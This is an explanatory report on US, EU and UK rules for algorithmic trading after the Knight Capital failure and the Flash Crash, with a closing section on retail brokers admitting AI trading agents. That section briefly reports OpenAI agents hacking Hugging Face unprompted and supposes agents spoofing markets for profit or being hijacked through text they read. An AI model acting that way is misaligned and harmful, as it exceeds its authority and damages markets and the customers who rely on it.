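Knight's failure was one of several technical failures in the markets in 2012. In March the exchange operator BATS abandoned the sale of its own shares after its software failed, and in May technical problems on Nasdaq disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook. A legal memo on Mondaq lists all three among the incidents behind Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014.

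Until then, the SEC had overseen exchanges' computers mainly through a voluntary inspection programme based on policy statements from 1989 and 1991. GAO recommended in 2004 that the SEC make the standards compulsory, because some participants had not dealt properly with the inspectors' recommendations. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) did so. An institution under the rule must:

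- keep written policies designed to give its systems enough capacity, resilience and security
- test its backup systems with its members, in coordination with other institutions
- correct disruptions, intrusions and breaches of the law, report them to the SEC and inform the members affected
- have objective, qualified people review its systems at least once a year
- send the SEC quarterly reports on important changes to its systems.

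The rule covered 44 institutions at first, according to the law firm Willkie's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014). They included 18 exchanges, seven clearing agencies and 14 of the larger alternative trading systems (ATSs). Brokers came under the rule only if they ran one of those ATSs, so it did not cover a broker's order router like Knight's.

The voluntary programme had never included ordinary brokers, and the Market Access Rule already applied to them. But the SEC conceded that some of the firms it had left out of Regulation SCI could pose risks to the market, as the law firm Akin Gump noted. *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*, by the brokers' trade group SIFMA, reports that two commissioners, Luis Aguilar and Kara Stein, wanted more work on this gap. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told staff to recommend whether brokers should face similar rules, according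 to Gibson Dunn (2014).

The SEC acted on the idea more than eight years later, in March 2023, when it proposed to add the largest brokers, defined by their assets or share of trading. The threshold for trading in stocks was 10% of dollar volume. Knight had handled about 10% of US share trading, so a firm of its size might or might not have qualified.

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the Regulation SCI proposal along with 13 others. It said only that it did not intend to issue final rules, and gave no reason specific to this proposal. Mikkelson and Occhipinto (2025), in *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*, attribute the withdrawals to a shift away from regulation under the new chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to pursue the changes later.

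The list in a note by the law firm Proskauer also includes a ban on volume-based exchange pricing for customers' orders. Volume discounts once gave brokers a reason to let fast traders use their market access without checks.

### FINRA's guidance and registration rule

Brokers did get advice on their software. In March 2015 FINRA published Regulatory Notice 15-09, on supervising algorithmic trading. It recommends that a firm:

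- bring together staff from different departments to assess the risks of its algorithms
- keep old versions of its code, track changes and control who can make them
- test new code away from live trading, then introduce it on a small scale
- monitor algorithms while they run and be able to disable them quickly
- make sure that compliance staff understand the strategies and talk to the developers.

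Many of the methods FINRA's notice suggests seem to be ones Knight had not used. FINRA stressed that the notice created no new legal duties, so a firm can choose other methods. But the firm still has a general duty to supervise its business, and FINRA can penalise it if its supervision is unreasonable.

FINRA's next measure, a compulsory registration rule, took effect on 30 January 2017. Anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for stocks, or who supervises that work from day to day, must register as a securities trader and pass an exam. A junior programmer who carries out a registered colleague's design does not have to register.

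The definition excludes a router that only passes whole orders to a market. Knight's SMARS split parent orders into child orders, so the person in charge of changing it would probably have needed to register. Registration might not have helped much, because noticing that one of eight servers had the wrong code did not require knowledge of securities law. FINRA wanted designers to know the trading rules, and the exam tests those rules rather than software engineering.

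### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

None of these rules covered futures, where the Flash Crash had begun. In late 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It included limits on the size and number of orders and standards for developing, testing and monitoring trading systems, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Publishes New Wide-Ranging Automated Trading Rule For Futures*. The trading firm, its futures broker and the exchange would each have applied controls.

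Two other parts of the proposal caused most of the controversy. Firms that used algorithms to trade directly on a futures exchange would have had to register with the CFTC, even if they traded only their own money. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, algorithmic traders would also have had to keep their source code (the instructions their programmers write) and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest in court. Firms would have had to record who made each important change to the code, when and why.

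Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chair, argued that investigators might need the code to reconstruct a market disruption, and that the agency already handled other confidential records. Trading firms replied that their code was their most valuable property and that a leak or hack could destroy its value. Some opponents also thought that inspection without a subpoena would violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The CFTC (2020) counted 54 comment letters, which included objections to the registration rule and the three levels of control as well as to code access.

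The CFTC offered a compromise in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which cut the three levels of control to two and narrowed the registration requirement to firms that traded heavily. Staff could demand source code without a subpoena only if the commissioners approved. Another 27 letters followed, and critics still called the rules too prescriptive, partly redundant and not worth their cost.

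The CFTC withdrew the whole plan in June 2020 over the objections of two commissioners. Brian Quintenz, who supported the withdrawal, called the attempt to get source code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional", according to FIA, the futures industry's trade group. He also argued that firms had widely adopted risk controls on their own. Rostin Behnam, who dissented, asked what the proposed replacement would do differently.

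The replacement, which the CFTC adopted in December 2020, consists of three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges can adapt the details to their own markets. The principles do not directly require trading firms to test their code or keep old versions of it.

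The opponents had a good argument for requiring a subpoena. The SEC traced changes in Knight's software back to 2003, so investigators can evidently learn a program's history after a failure without a standing right to inspect the code, provided the firm has kept the records. The CFTC could have required firms to preserve their code and left access to the ordinary subpoena process. Instead, it withdrew the whole proposal, including the record-keeping requirement.

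### Europe's more detailed rules

The European Union adopted more prescriptive rules in MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, which has applied since January 2018. A firm must notify its regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator can ask for a description of its strategies, limits and controls. High-frequency traders need authorisation even if they trade only with their own money, a requirement similar to the registration that the CFTC abandoned.

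A detailed regulation known as RTS 6 sets out what the firm must do:

| Stage | Duty under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Before use | Test the algorithm separately from live trading, and have a designated person authorise its use |
| First live trading | Limit the number of securities, orders and venues, and the size of positions |
| Each order | Apply limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages |
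| While it runs | Monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Assess and validate systems and controls, and test them with twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months |

The duty to cancel orders is called "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one group and leave the rest. Its risk managers write the annual validation report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it.

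A less famous requirement is that a firm must limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself, and the system must shut down at that limit until a designated employee restarts it. Power Peg made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so almost any sensible limit would have stopped it. An alert within five seconds would also have helped, because Knight's unwanted positions would have been about $12 million by then, assuming they grew at the average rate.

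However, the firm again chooses the number. Citigroup's London broker was subject to the British version of these rules in 2022, when its loose limits let through part of the $444 billion basket. Detailed rules make it harder for a firm to leave out a control, but they help less when the firm has the control and has set it badly.

Recent changes have mostly added to these duties. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required investment firms, as well as exchanges and clearinghouses, to manage technology risks, test their systems and report major incidents. In June 2025, the SEC dropped its plan to extend comparable duties to large brokers. A revision of MiFID II, which member states had to write into national law by September 2025, changed the rules on trading halts but left the main duties of algorithmic traders in place.

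Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of controls at firms that trade their own money, and it found weaknesses in some of their annual self-assessments.

### The consolidated audit trail

The SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail (CAT), a single record of all US stock and options orders, 20 days after the Flash Crash. At the time, regulators had to piece events together from separate sources, and the standard reports they could request from brokers showed completed trades but not cancelled orders, which are essential evidence of spoofing. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but the exchanges and FINRA, which had to build the CAT, did not finish until July 2024.

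Suppose a broker receives an order for 1,000 shares and its router sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The broker reports the original order and both child orders, and each exchange reports what it received and what traded. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) uses identifiers in these reports to link them into one history. In Knight's case, it would have traced millions of trades back to 212 customer orders. But firms have until the next morning to report, so the CAT can help explain a failure only after it has happened.

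The main complaint is cost. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough comparison with the original plan:

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | $1.61 |

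The budget was more than four times the estimate, but the volume of data was more than ten times what the SEC had expected. Although the expected and actual counts may not define a record in exactly the same way, poor management cannot fully explain the overrun. Automated quoting produces much of the data. The number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

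The other complaint was about privacy. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The SEC removed personal details in stages, and since January 2026 the CAT no longer has to collect investors' names and addresses, so investigators must ask brokers for them. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan* (2026) reported that in March the SEC also allowed the CAT's operators to delete data after three years and take longer to process it. The CAT's 2026 budget is about $156 million.

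After a lawsuit over who should pay, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement in 2025. Opponents challenged its replacement in March 2026.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the CAT itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as before. SIFMA supports the plan, and FINRA, Nasdaq and Citadel had already backed funding by Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Public comments are due by 25 January 2027. Direct control would make the SEC alone accountable for the costs, but the CAT would depend on Congress's annual decisions about the agency's budget.

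The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. That is more than 600 times the average winning margin in the London races, so brokers' timestamps could not show which of two fast firms had acted first. The EU requires high-frequency traders' clocks to be accurate to within 100 microseconds, which is still slightly longer than the average margin.

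### Which duties lasted

| Duty | Position in December 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Systems rules for exchanges and clearinghouses | In force | Regulators could not enforce a voluntary programme |
| The same rules for the largest brokers | Withdrawn in 2025 | None specific to this proposal |
| Registration of people who design stock-trading algorithms | In force | Designers should know the trading rules |
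| Registration, testing and code records for futures traders | Withdrawn in 2020 | Cost, rigid rules and the secrecy of code |
| Testing, kill functions and annual self-assessment in the EU and UK | In force | Algorithms can overload or disrupt markets |
| A single record of US orders | In force, with less personal data | Regulators need to follow orders across markets |

Timing probably mattered as much as cost in determining which US proposals failed, since the CAT went ahead even though its budget was several times the original estimate. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in less than ten months and Regulation SCI in 20. Regulation AT was pending for four and a half years, and the plan to extend Regulation SCI was pending for 27 months. For both delayed proposals, a new president had appointed a new chair before the agency reached a final vote, and the new leadership wanted fewer rules.

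## Attempts to slow the race

The Market Access Rule, trading halts and testing requirements limit the damage that fast programs can do, but they don't remove the reward for speed. Some economists and a few exchanges have instead tried to change how exchanges handle orders so that arriving first is worth less.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim, who described the arms race in 2015, proposed to end it by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects messages for a short fixed interval and treats everything that arrives within it as simultaneous. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, describe a version that works like this:

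1. The exchange accepts orders and cancellations during the interval but makes no trades.
2. When the interval ends, it carries out all the cancellations.
3. It combines the new orders with those left from earlier intervals and adds up how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price.
4. It finds a price at which the two sides balance. Everyone who trades gets that price.
5. If too many orders compete at the same price, those left from earlier intervals go first, and a random draw settles the rest.

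Take a market maker that is offering 200 shares at $10.02 when news makes the stock worth $10.10. These messages arrive within a single interval of one millisecond:

| Microseconds after the interval opens | Message |
|---:|---|
| 400 | Firm A bids for 200 shares at up to $10.05 |
| 405 | Firm B bids for 200 shares at up to $10.08 |
| 480 | Firm C bids for 200 shares at up to $10.09 |
| 490 | The market maker cancels its offer |

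In continuous trading, Firm A buys the shares at $10.02 and gains $16. In the auction, nobody buys them because the exchange processes the cancellation first, even though it arrived last.

Now suppose the market maker fails to cancel. At $10.02 the firms want 600 shares and only 200 are on offer, so the price has to rise. Supply matches demand at any price from $10.08 to $10.09, and the exchange picks the price closest to the last midpoint, which is $10.08. Firm C gets the shares because it bid the most, although its order came last. It gains $4, and the market maker loses $4 instead of $16. If two firms had bid the full $10.10, no firm would have gained anything.

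Speed still matters when the end of an interval happens to fall between two messages. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for the chance that two racing orders land in the same batch, assuming that news is equally likely to come at any moment. With an interval of length *b* and a lead of *d*, the chance is (*b* − *d*)/*b*. The faster firm therefore gets into an earlier auction with probability *d*/*b*:

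| Interval | Lead of 1 microsecond | Lead of 79 microseconds (London average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 millisecond | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 5 seconds | 0.00002% | 0.0016% |

In continuous trading, any lead at all usually wins the race.

The change also affects what investors pay. To the earlier model of the spread, Budish, Lee and Shim add traders with private information. If *p* is the number of times a day that such a trader learns something first, and the other letters mean what they did before, the condition for the spread in continuous trading is:

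*a* × *s*/2 = (*j* + *p*) × *L*

With batch auctions, the public news term *j* drops out:

*a* × *s*/2 = *p* × *L*

The spread becomes narrower but does not vanish.

### The cost of waiting

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) objects that batch auctions make every trader wait, including those for whom delay is expensive, and leave traders unsure whether their orders will trade. How much this matters depends on the interval, and Budish, Lee and Shim have in mind one of less than a millisecond. Even in SPY, the busiest US security in 2018, 97.6% of milliseconds on an average day passed with no trade and no change in the best quotes, so few investors would notice the wait.

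Frequent batch auctions are a remedy for latency arbitrage, but auctions this short would probably do little to prevent events like the Flash Crash. According to *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), batching reduces an order's effect on the price only if the order is smaller than the volume that normally trades in one interval. To make prices noticeably more stable, an exchange might have to hold auctions only once an hour, and traders would then start trading elsewhere between auctions.

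European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that these auctions grew after MiFID II capped trading on venues that do not display orders. Many users may therefore have wanted a substitute for hidden trading more than an escape from fast traders. The auctions also depend on continuous trading, because they set their prices within the best bid and offer on other markets.

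### Taiwan goes the other way

The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. The auctions had lasted 5 to 5.2 seconds, according to The TRADE. The exchange told Bloomberg that it had been the only major market to hold such auctions throughout regular trading, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*.

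Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that the switch made trading more expensive. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports the opposite:

| After the switch to continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders | Rose | – |
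| Cost of trading | Rose | Bid-ask spreads narrowed |
| Orders on display | Liquidity worsened | Depth more than doubled, and rose four- to fivefold in the busiest stocks |

Citadel Securities is a market maker that earns its money in continuous markets, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The academics' result also fits the theory better. But the two studies disagree even about whether more shares were on display, and the timing makes the switch hard to study. Taiwan's main share index fell 3.7% on the first day, at the height of the pandemic panic, so a simple comparison of the periods before and after would confuse the effect of the new system with that of the virus.

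Taiwan's experience is also weak evidence about the auctions that economists now propose. Its batches lasted about five seconds, 5,000 times as long as a one-millisecond batch, so orders waited about two and a half seconds on average. Investors might reasonably prefer continuous trading to such long waits and still gain from a much shorter batch.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Its speed bump is symmetric because it delays orders to trade and cancellations equally. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade against a quote but lets cancellations through at once.

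A symmetric delay does not change who wins a race between two traders, since both start 350 microseconds later. It protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange itself adjusts to follow the best quotes on all exchanges. The exchange's own adjustments do not pass through the delay. Suppose the price moves on another exchange at time zero (all the arrival times are invented):

| Microseconds until the message takes effect | No delay | Symmetric delay | Asymmetric delay |
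|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast trader's order | 200 | 550 | 550 |
| Market maker's cancellation | 205 | 555 | 205 |
| Exchange's adjustment of pegged orders | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| **Does the market maker's quote escape?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Do pegged orders escape?** | No | Yes | Yes |

IEX's design therefore removes only part of latency arbitrage. An asymmetric speed bump can remove nearly all of it if the delay is longer than the fast trader's lead. A 350-microsecond delay would be more than four times the average winning margin in London.

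The drawback is that a market maker can withdraw its quote while an investor's order is still waiting in the delay. Quincy Data (2025), an affiliate of the microwave company McKay Brothers, told the SEC that quotes behind an asymmetric delay are not "firm" and that Rule 611 should not protect them. Its definition of an asymmetric delay also covers exchanges that delay incoming orders but reprice others without delay, as IEX does with pegged orders. Quincy sells fast data, so it has a reason to dislike speed bumps, but its point about firm quotes is fair.

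In 2005 the SEC interpreted Rule 611's requirement of immediate access as prohibiting any intentional delay. In 2016 it reinterpreted the requirement to allow delays too short to interfere with access. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed an asymmetric speed bump in 2017, which would delay some orders but not others, and larger exchanges strongly opposed it. The New York Stock Exchange's parent group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the plan in 2018.

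### Why exchanges keep the race going

Budish, Lee and Shim argue that exchanges have little reason to end the race because they make so much money from it. Any listed stock can trade on any US exchange, and brokers can easily compare prices, so an exchange that charges more for trading loses business. The average fee in 2015 was about $0.0001 a share for each side, or 10 cents for 1,000 shares. But only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's matching engine. The three main exchange groups together earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from co-location, connections and fast data, several times what they earned from trading fees. At 10% annual growth, revenue from these services would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

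In their model, each exchange chooses between continuous trading and batch auctions:

| Choice | Exchange that uses batch auctions | Exchange that trades continuously |
|---|---|---|
| All trade continuously | – | Earns money from selling speed |
| One uses batch auctions | Wins the trading and can charge higher fees | Earns nothing |
| Several use batch auctions | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |

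A single innovator would succeed because its narrower spreads would attract investors. Rival exchanges would then copy it, competition would push trading fees back to zero, and no exchange could sell speed. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one among the trading firms, except that the exchanges do best as a group by letting the race continue.

Whether an exchange gains by switching to batch auctions can depend on how quickly its rivals copy it. In an invented example, an exchange earns $5 million a year from selling speed, which at a 5% discount rate is worth $100 million today. If it switched, it would earn $80 million a year until its rivals copied it. Those profits would be worth about $76 million today if copying took one year, which is too little to justify switching, but about $149 million if it took two years, which is enough.

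Budish, Lee and Shim therefore think a regulator could end the race without ordering every exchange to change. It could ban imitation for a time, much as US drug regulators give some unpatentable medicines a period without competition. They estimate that one or two years might be enough. The regulator could also make approval as an exchange cheaper and more certain. IEX raised more than $100 million before it won approval.

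The Cato Institute puts more of the blame on the SEC. It argues that the main cost of adopting batch auctions would be getting the agency's approval, and that rivals could then copy the design without bearing that cost. Budish, Lee and Shim also count approval costs and imitation among the obstacles, but the two explanations differ over whether exchanges would still hold back if approval were free. There is some evidence that they would. The Chicago exchange, which proposed the most complete remedy, earned little from speed, and the exchanges that earned more opposed the remedy.

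A different reply is that exchanges keep continuous trading because their customers want it. Europe provides some evidence against the model, since batch auctions there have run alongside continuous trading for years without replacing it. However, the model assumes that brokers always send orders to the exchange with the best price, which is less true in Europe, where there is no equivalent of Rule 611.

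Investors could also fund a batch exchange themselves. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest they have not done so because latency arbitrage costs each investor little, while the exchanges and trading firms that benefit from it have a great deal to lose.

### The plan to abolish Rule 611

On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611 and Rule 610(e). Rule 611 bans trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. Rule 610(e) restricts quotes that match or cross those of other exchanges, such as a bid at $10.02 when another exchange is offering shares at $10.02. Options would keep their own version of both rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). The Market Access Rule would need a small amendment because it makes an exception for orders that brokers route to comply with Rule 611.

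Comments were due by 17 August. In October, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that changes could come in early 2027. According to Gayed, the SEC also plans to revise the cap on exchanges' trading fees, the minimum price step and the rules on market data.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, voted against Rule 611 as a commissioner in 2005, and his *Statement At The SEC Open Meeting On The Trade-Through Rule* (2026) calls it "a grave misstep". Supporters of repeal expect less fragmentation, because brokers could ignore an exchange that rarely had the best price or many shares to offer. Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026) also says that small exchanges could come under more pressure.

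The SEC also suspects that the rule has discouraged new designs by pushing exchanges towards matching orders by price and time of arrival. Repeal would end protection for every exchange's quotes, so an exchange could run longer auctions or delays without losing a protection that its rivals kept. But the theory of Budish, Lee and Shim suggests that a new exchange with better prices wins business because brokers have to take notice of its quotes, which repeal would make easier to overlook. Repeal might also close some small exchanges, which have the least to lose from ending the race.

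Malinova and Park (2026), in *Proposed Rescission of Rule 611 and Rule 610(e) of Regulation NMS*, argue that repeal would directly reduce the race. They studied Canada, which has a similar rule, using 2013 records that identified traders on all of its stock markets. Brokers often split an order to reach the best price on several exchanges. When the first part arrived, fast traders guessed that more was coming and raced to the other exchanges ahead of it. Malinova and Park conclude that repeal would remove the source of this predictability. This conclusion seems too strong, because brokers would still have to split large orders. Repeal might make the pattern less common and harder to predict.

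They also warn that investors could get worse prices. They cite research in which 79% to 86% of orders in large stocks traded at the best available price in Europe, where brokers need only take "all reasonable steps" to get a good result. Traders may also post fewer good quotes if others are free to trade past them.

Critics give these risks more weight. MEMX (2026), an exchange operator, expects repeal alone to reduce the number of displayed orders, and wants the SEC to change other rules at the same time. AFREF's *Comment on SEC Repeal of Rule 611 and 610(e)* (2026) points to crypto trading, which has no such rule and where brokers and market makers earn far more per dollar traded. Crypto markets differ from stock markets in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Individual investors sent the SEC a form letter, *Letter Type B* (2026), that quotes the agency's own warning that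 wholesalers might give them worse prices. Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, also opposes repeal, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026).

Neither outcome would stop the basic race over outdated quotes, because exchanges would remain free to process messages one at a time.

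## What the history shows about AI autonomy

Trading programs normally follow rules that their designers wrote in advance. In 2026 several retail brokers began to accept orders from AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by operating other software. A customer can tell an agent in plain English to keep a portfolio balanced or to invest in chip makers, and the agent chooses what to buy and when. Knight's router had less freedom, because customers had already decided what to trade.

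AI agents that trade send their orders through the same brokers and markets as everyone else, so some of the controls described above apply to them directly. For agents that write code or send e-mails, trading is only an analogy, and it fits some kinds of work much better than others.

### AI agents at retail brokers

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a broker for individual investors, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading system. The customer opens a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it. Robinhood sends a notification of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent by tapping a button. The service began with shares, but Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Robinhood has since added options and lets agents trade around the clock.

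Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to outside services. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that an agent can see the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, even though it can trade in only one. The customer can approve each order or let the agent trade without asking.

Robinhood's terms leave the risk with the customer. The company warns that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and may be difficult to stop in real time. It also says it does not supervise, monitor or audit them.

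Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services, and the crypto exchange Coinbase announced its own in June. Schwab and E*TRADE were not on Crowdfund Insider's list, and the publication attributed their absence to fear of risk and unanswered regulatory questions. So competition has not yet forced every broker to admit agents. Customers do not seem to be in a race either, since someone who rebalances a pension once a month loses only time by doing it by hand.

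Professional firms have moved more slowly. The most common use of AI in trading is in small parts of larger systems, such as a module that recommends where to send an order, according to the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body (FMSB, 2026). *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

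### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives sent 13 questions about these services to the SEC and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had approved any of the launches and whether it required limits on funding, positions or order size. They also asked whether a broker keeps all its usual duties if the customer brings an agent from another company, and under what circumstances an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Other questions dealt with false information, attempts to hijack an agent through text it reads, and agents that all trade the same way.

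The members urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that brokers and advisers use with investors. The agency had dropped it in June 2025, along with the plan to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) reports that more than a dozen members of Congress thought the 2023 proposal defined the technology broadly enough to include spreadsheets.

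*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The lack of a reply may mean little, because the SEC does not have to answer such a letter and agencies often reply late or privately to members of the minority party.

The SEC's chair had already given a general answer in a speech published less than three weeks before Robinhood's launch. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules, and said the SEC would not tell firms which models to use. According to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the SEC and FINRA have both stated unequivocally that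 a firm's obligations do not depend on its technology.

This settles the matter if a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers, but not in Robinhood's case, as elmerdata.ai points out. Robinhood supplies the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects the two, so any of them could say that somebody else deployed the agent.

### Checks that apply whoever wrote the order

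The Market Access Rule applies to the broker that sends an order to an exchange or alternative trading system (ATS), whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent wrote the order. If a wholesaler fills the order from its own holdings, as usually happens with small orders, the order never reaches an exchange and the rule does not cover the trade. The customer's broker still confirms that the account can pay for the trade.

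Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agent's account and lets it trade without approval. These are some of the ways it could go wrong:

| What the agent does | Would an ordinary check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Orders $500,000 of shares | Yes, because the account cannot pay for them |
| Bids $500 for a share that trades at $50 | Yes, if the broker compares the bid with the market price |
| Sends the same $100 order 60 times | A test for duplicates might, and otherwise the money runs out after 50 |
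| Puts all $5,000 into one tiny company because of a false rumour | No |
| Posts offers and withdraws them to push the price down | Probably not, though surveillance might find the pattern later |
| Sells a popular fund at the same moment as 100,000 other agents | No, though a trading halt might follow |

Much of the protection comes from the separate account, a capital threshold that the customer sets by choosing how much to deposit. It limits losses even if nobody understands why the agent is trading. As long as the agent can't borrow or trade products that can lose more than they cost, the customer cannot lose more than $5,000. Robinhood plans to add futures, which can lose more than the deposit behind them, so the limit will need more careful design once they are available.

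The order for the tiny company raises the question of suitability. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker that recommends a trade to an individual to act in that customer's best interest. Robinhood says it does not recommend the agents, and the customer chose one from elsewhere, so it's unclear whether anyone has made a recommendation in the legal sense. LexBlog asks whether the agent's choices count as investment advice and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the broker or the firm that licensed the software. Its lawyers think the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation.

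Rules about intent are even harder to apply to AI agents. US commodities law makes intent part of the definition of spoofing, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty. An agent might adopt the same tactic just because it makes money, even if neither its owner nor its developer wanted or foresaw it. According to LexBlog, the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but its December 2024 guidance on AI did not explain how rules about intent apply to an autonomous system.

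In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could take the place of intent if no person is behind a financial crime. One possible answer is the standard in the Market Access Rule, which lets a regulator penalise a broker for an unreasonable control without showing that anyone meant harm. But that rule applies to brokers, and no equivalent yet applies to the developers of agents.

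### When many agents make the same trade

If 100,000 agents each sold $5,000 of the same fund, the total would be $500 million. About 820,000 such sales would match the $4.1 billion futures sale in the Flash Crash. Each order would be small and affordable, so no broker's check would block it.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC before Atkins, predicted that many institutions would come to rely on the same AI model or data source, and that this would cause a financial crisis. Frazier supports the prediction with an episode from 2024, when the ride-hailing company Lyft mistakenly announced that a measure of its profitability would rise by 500 basis points instead of 50. Trading programs rushed to buy, and the shares rose by 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. Price bands for single stocks do not apply after hours, so agents that trade around the clock will often trade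 without them.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects the danger to shrink as the number of models grows, because firms profit from having a strategy that others lack. His argument seems fair for strategies but weaker for errors in the data. The programs that bought Lyft could have used different models and still made the same mistake, because they read the same wrong number.

Nobody knows yet how similarly AI agents would behave in a real panic. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raises the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The United States already has market-wide halts, but these respond to falling prices, whatever the cause.

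Other proposals would change how orders work or what regulators can see. Albert Kyle, one of the economists who studied the Flash Crash, proposes that traders state how many shares they want and the maximum speed at which they will buy, so that orders fill gradually over the day. Andrew Lo of MIT has designed a way for large institutions to encrypt reports of their activities, so that regulators could see a dangerous build-up without learning who was behind it. Neither idea has made much progress with regulators, according to Frazier. Kyle's would help more with herding, because buyers would have time to respond if 100,000 agents sold over six hours.

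### The Flash Crash as a warning about AI

Several writers on AI risk cite the Flash Crash as a precedent but disagree on what it shows. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats it as an example of gradual loss of control, because prices collapsed in minutes after a move to automated trading that had taken years. Chin concludes that AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability, by spreading slowly through a system until the system failed all at once.

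*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies the same crash as a sudden failure, in which connected systems pass a tipping point faster than people can respond, and contrasts such failures with harms that build up slowly. The difference is partly in labels, since both works accept that the weakness developed before the crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more careful about the cause, citing later research that found high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

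Futures prices began to rise after an automatic safeguard had paused trading for five seconds, which is hardly long enough for a person to understand the problem. The record therefore gives little support to the claim, made by both *The AI Risk Spectrum* and Frazier, that human intervention brought about the recovery. For AI, the pause suggests that a control that works without human judgement can help even when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong.

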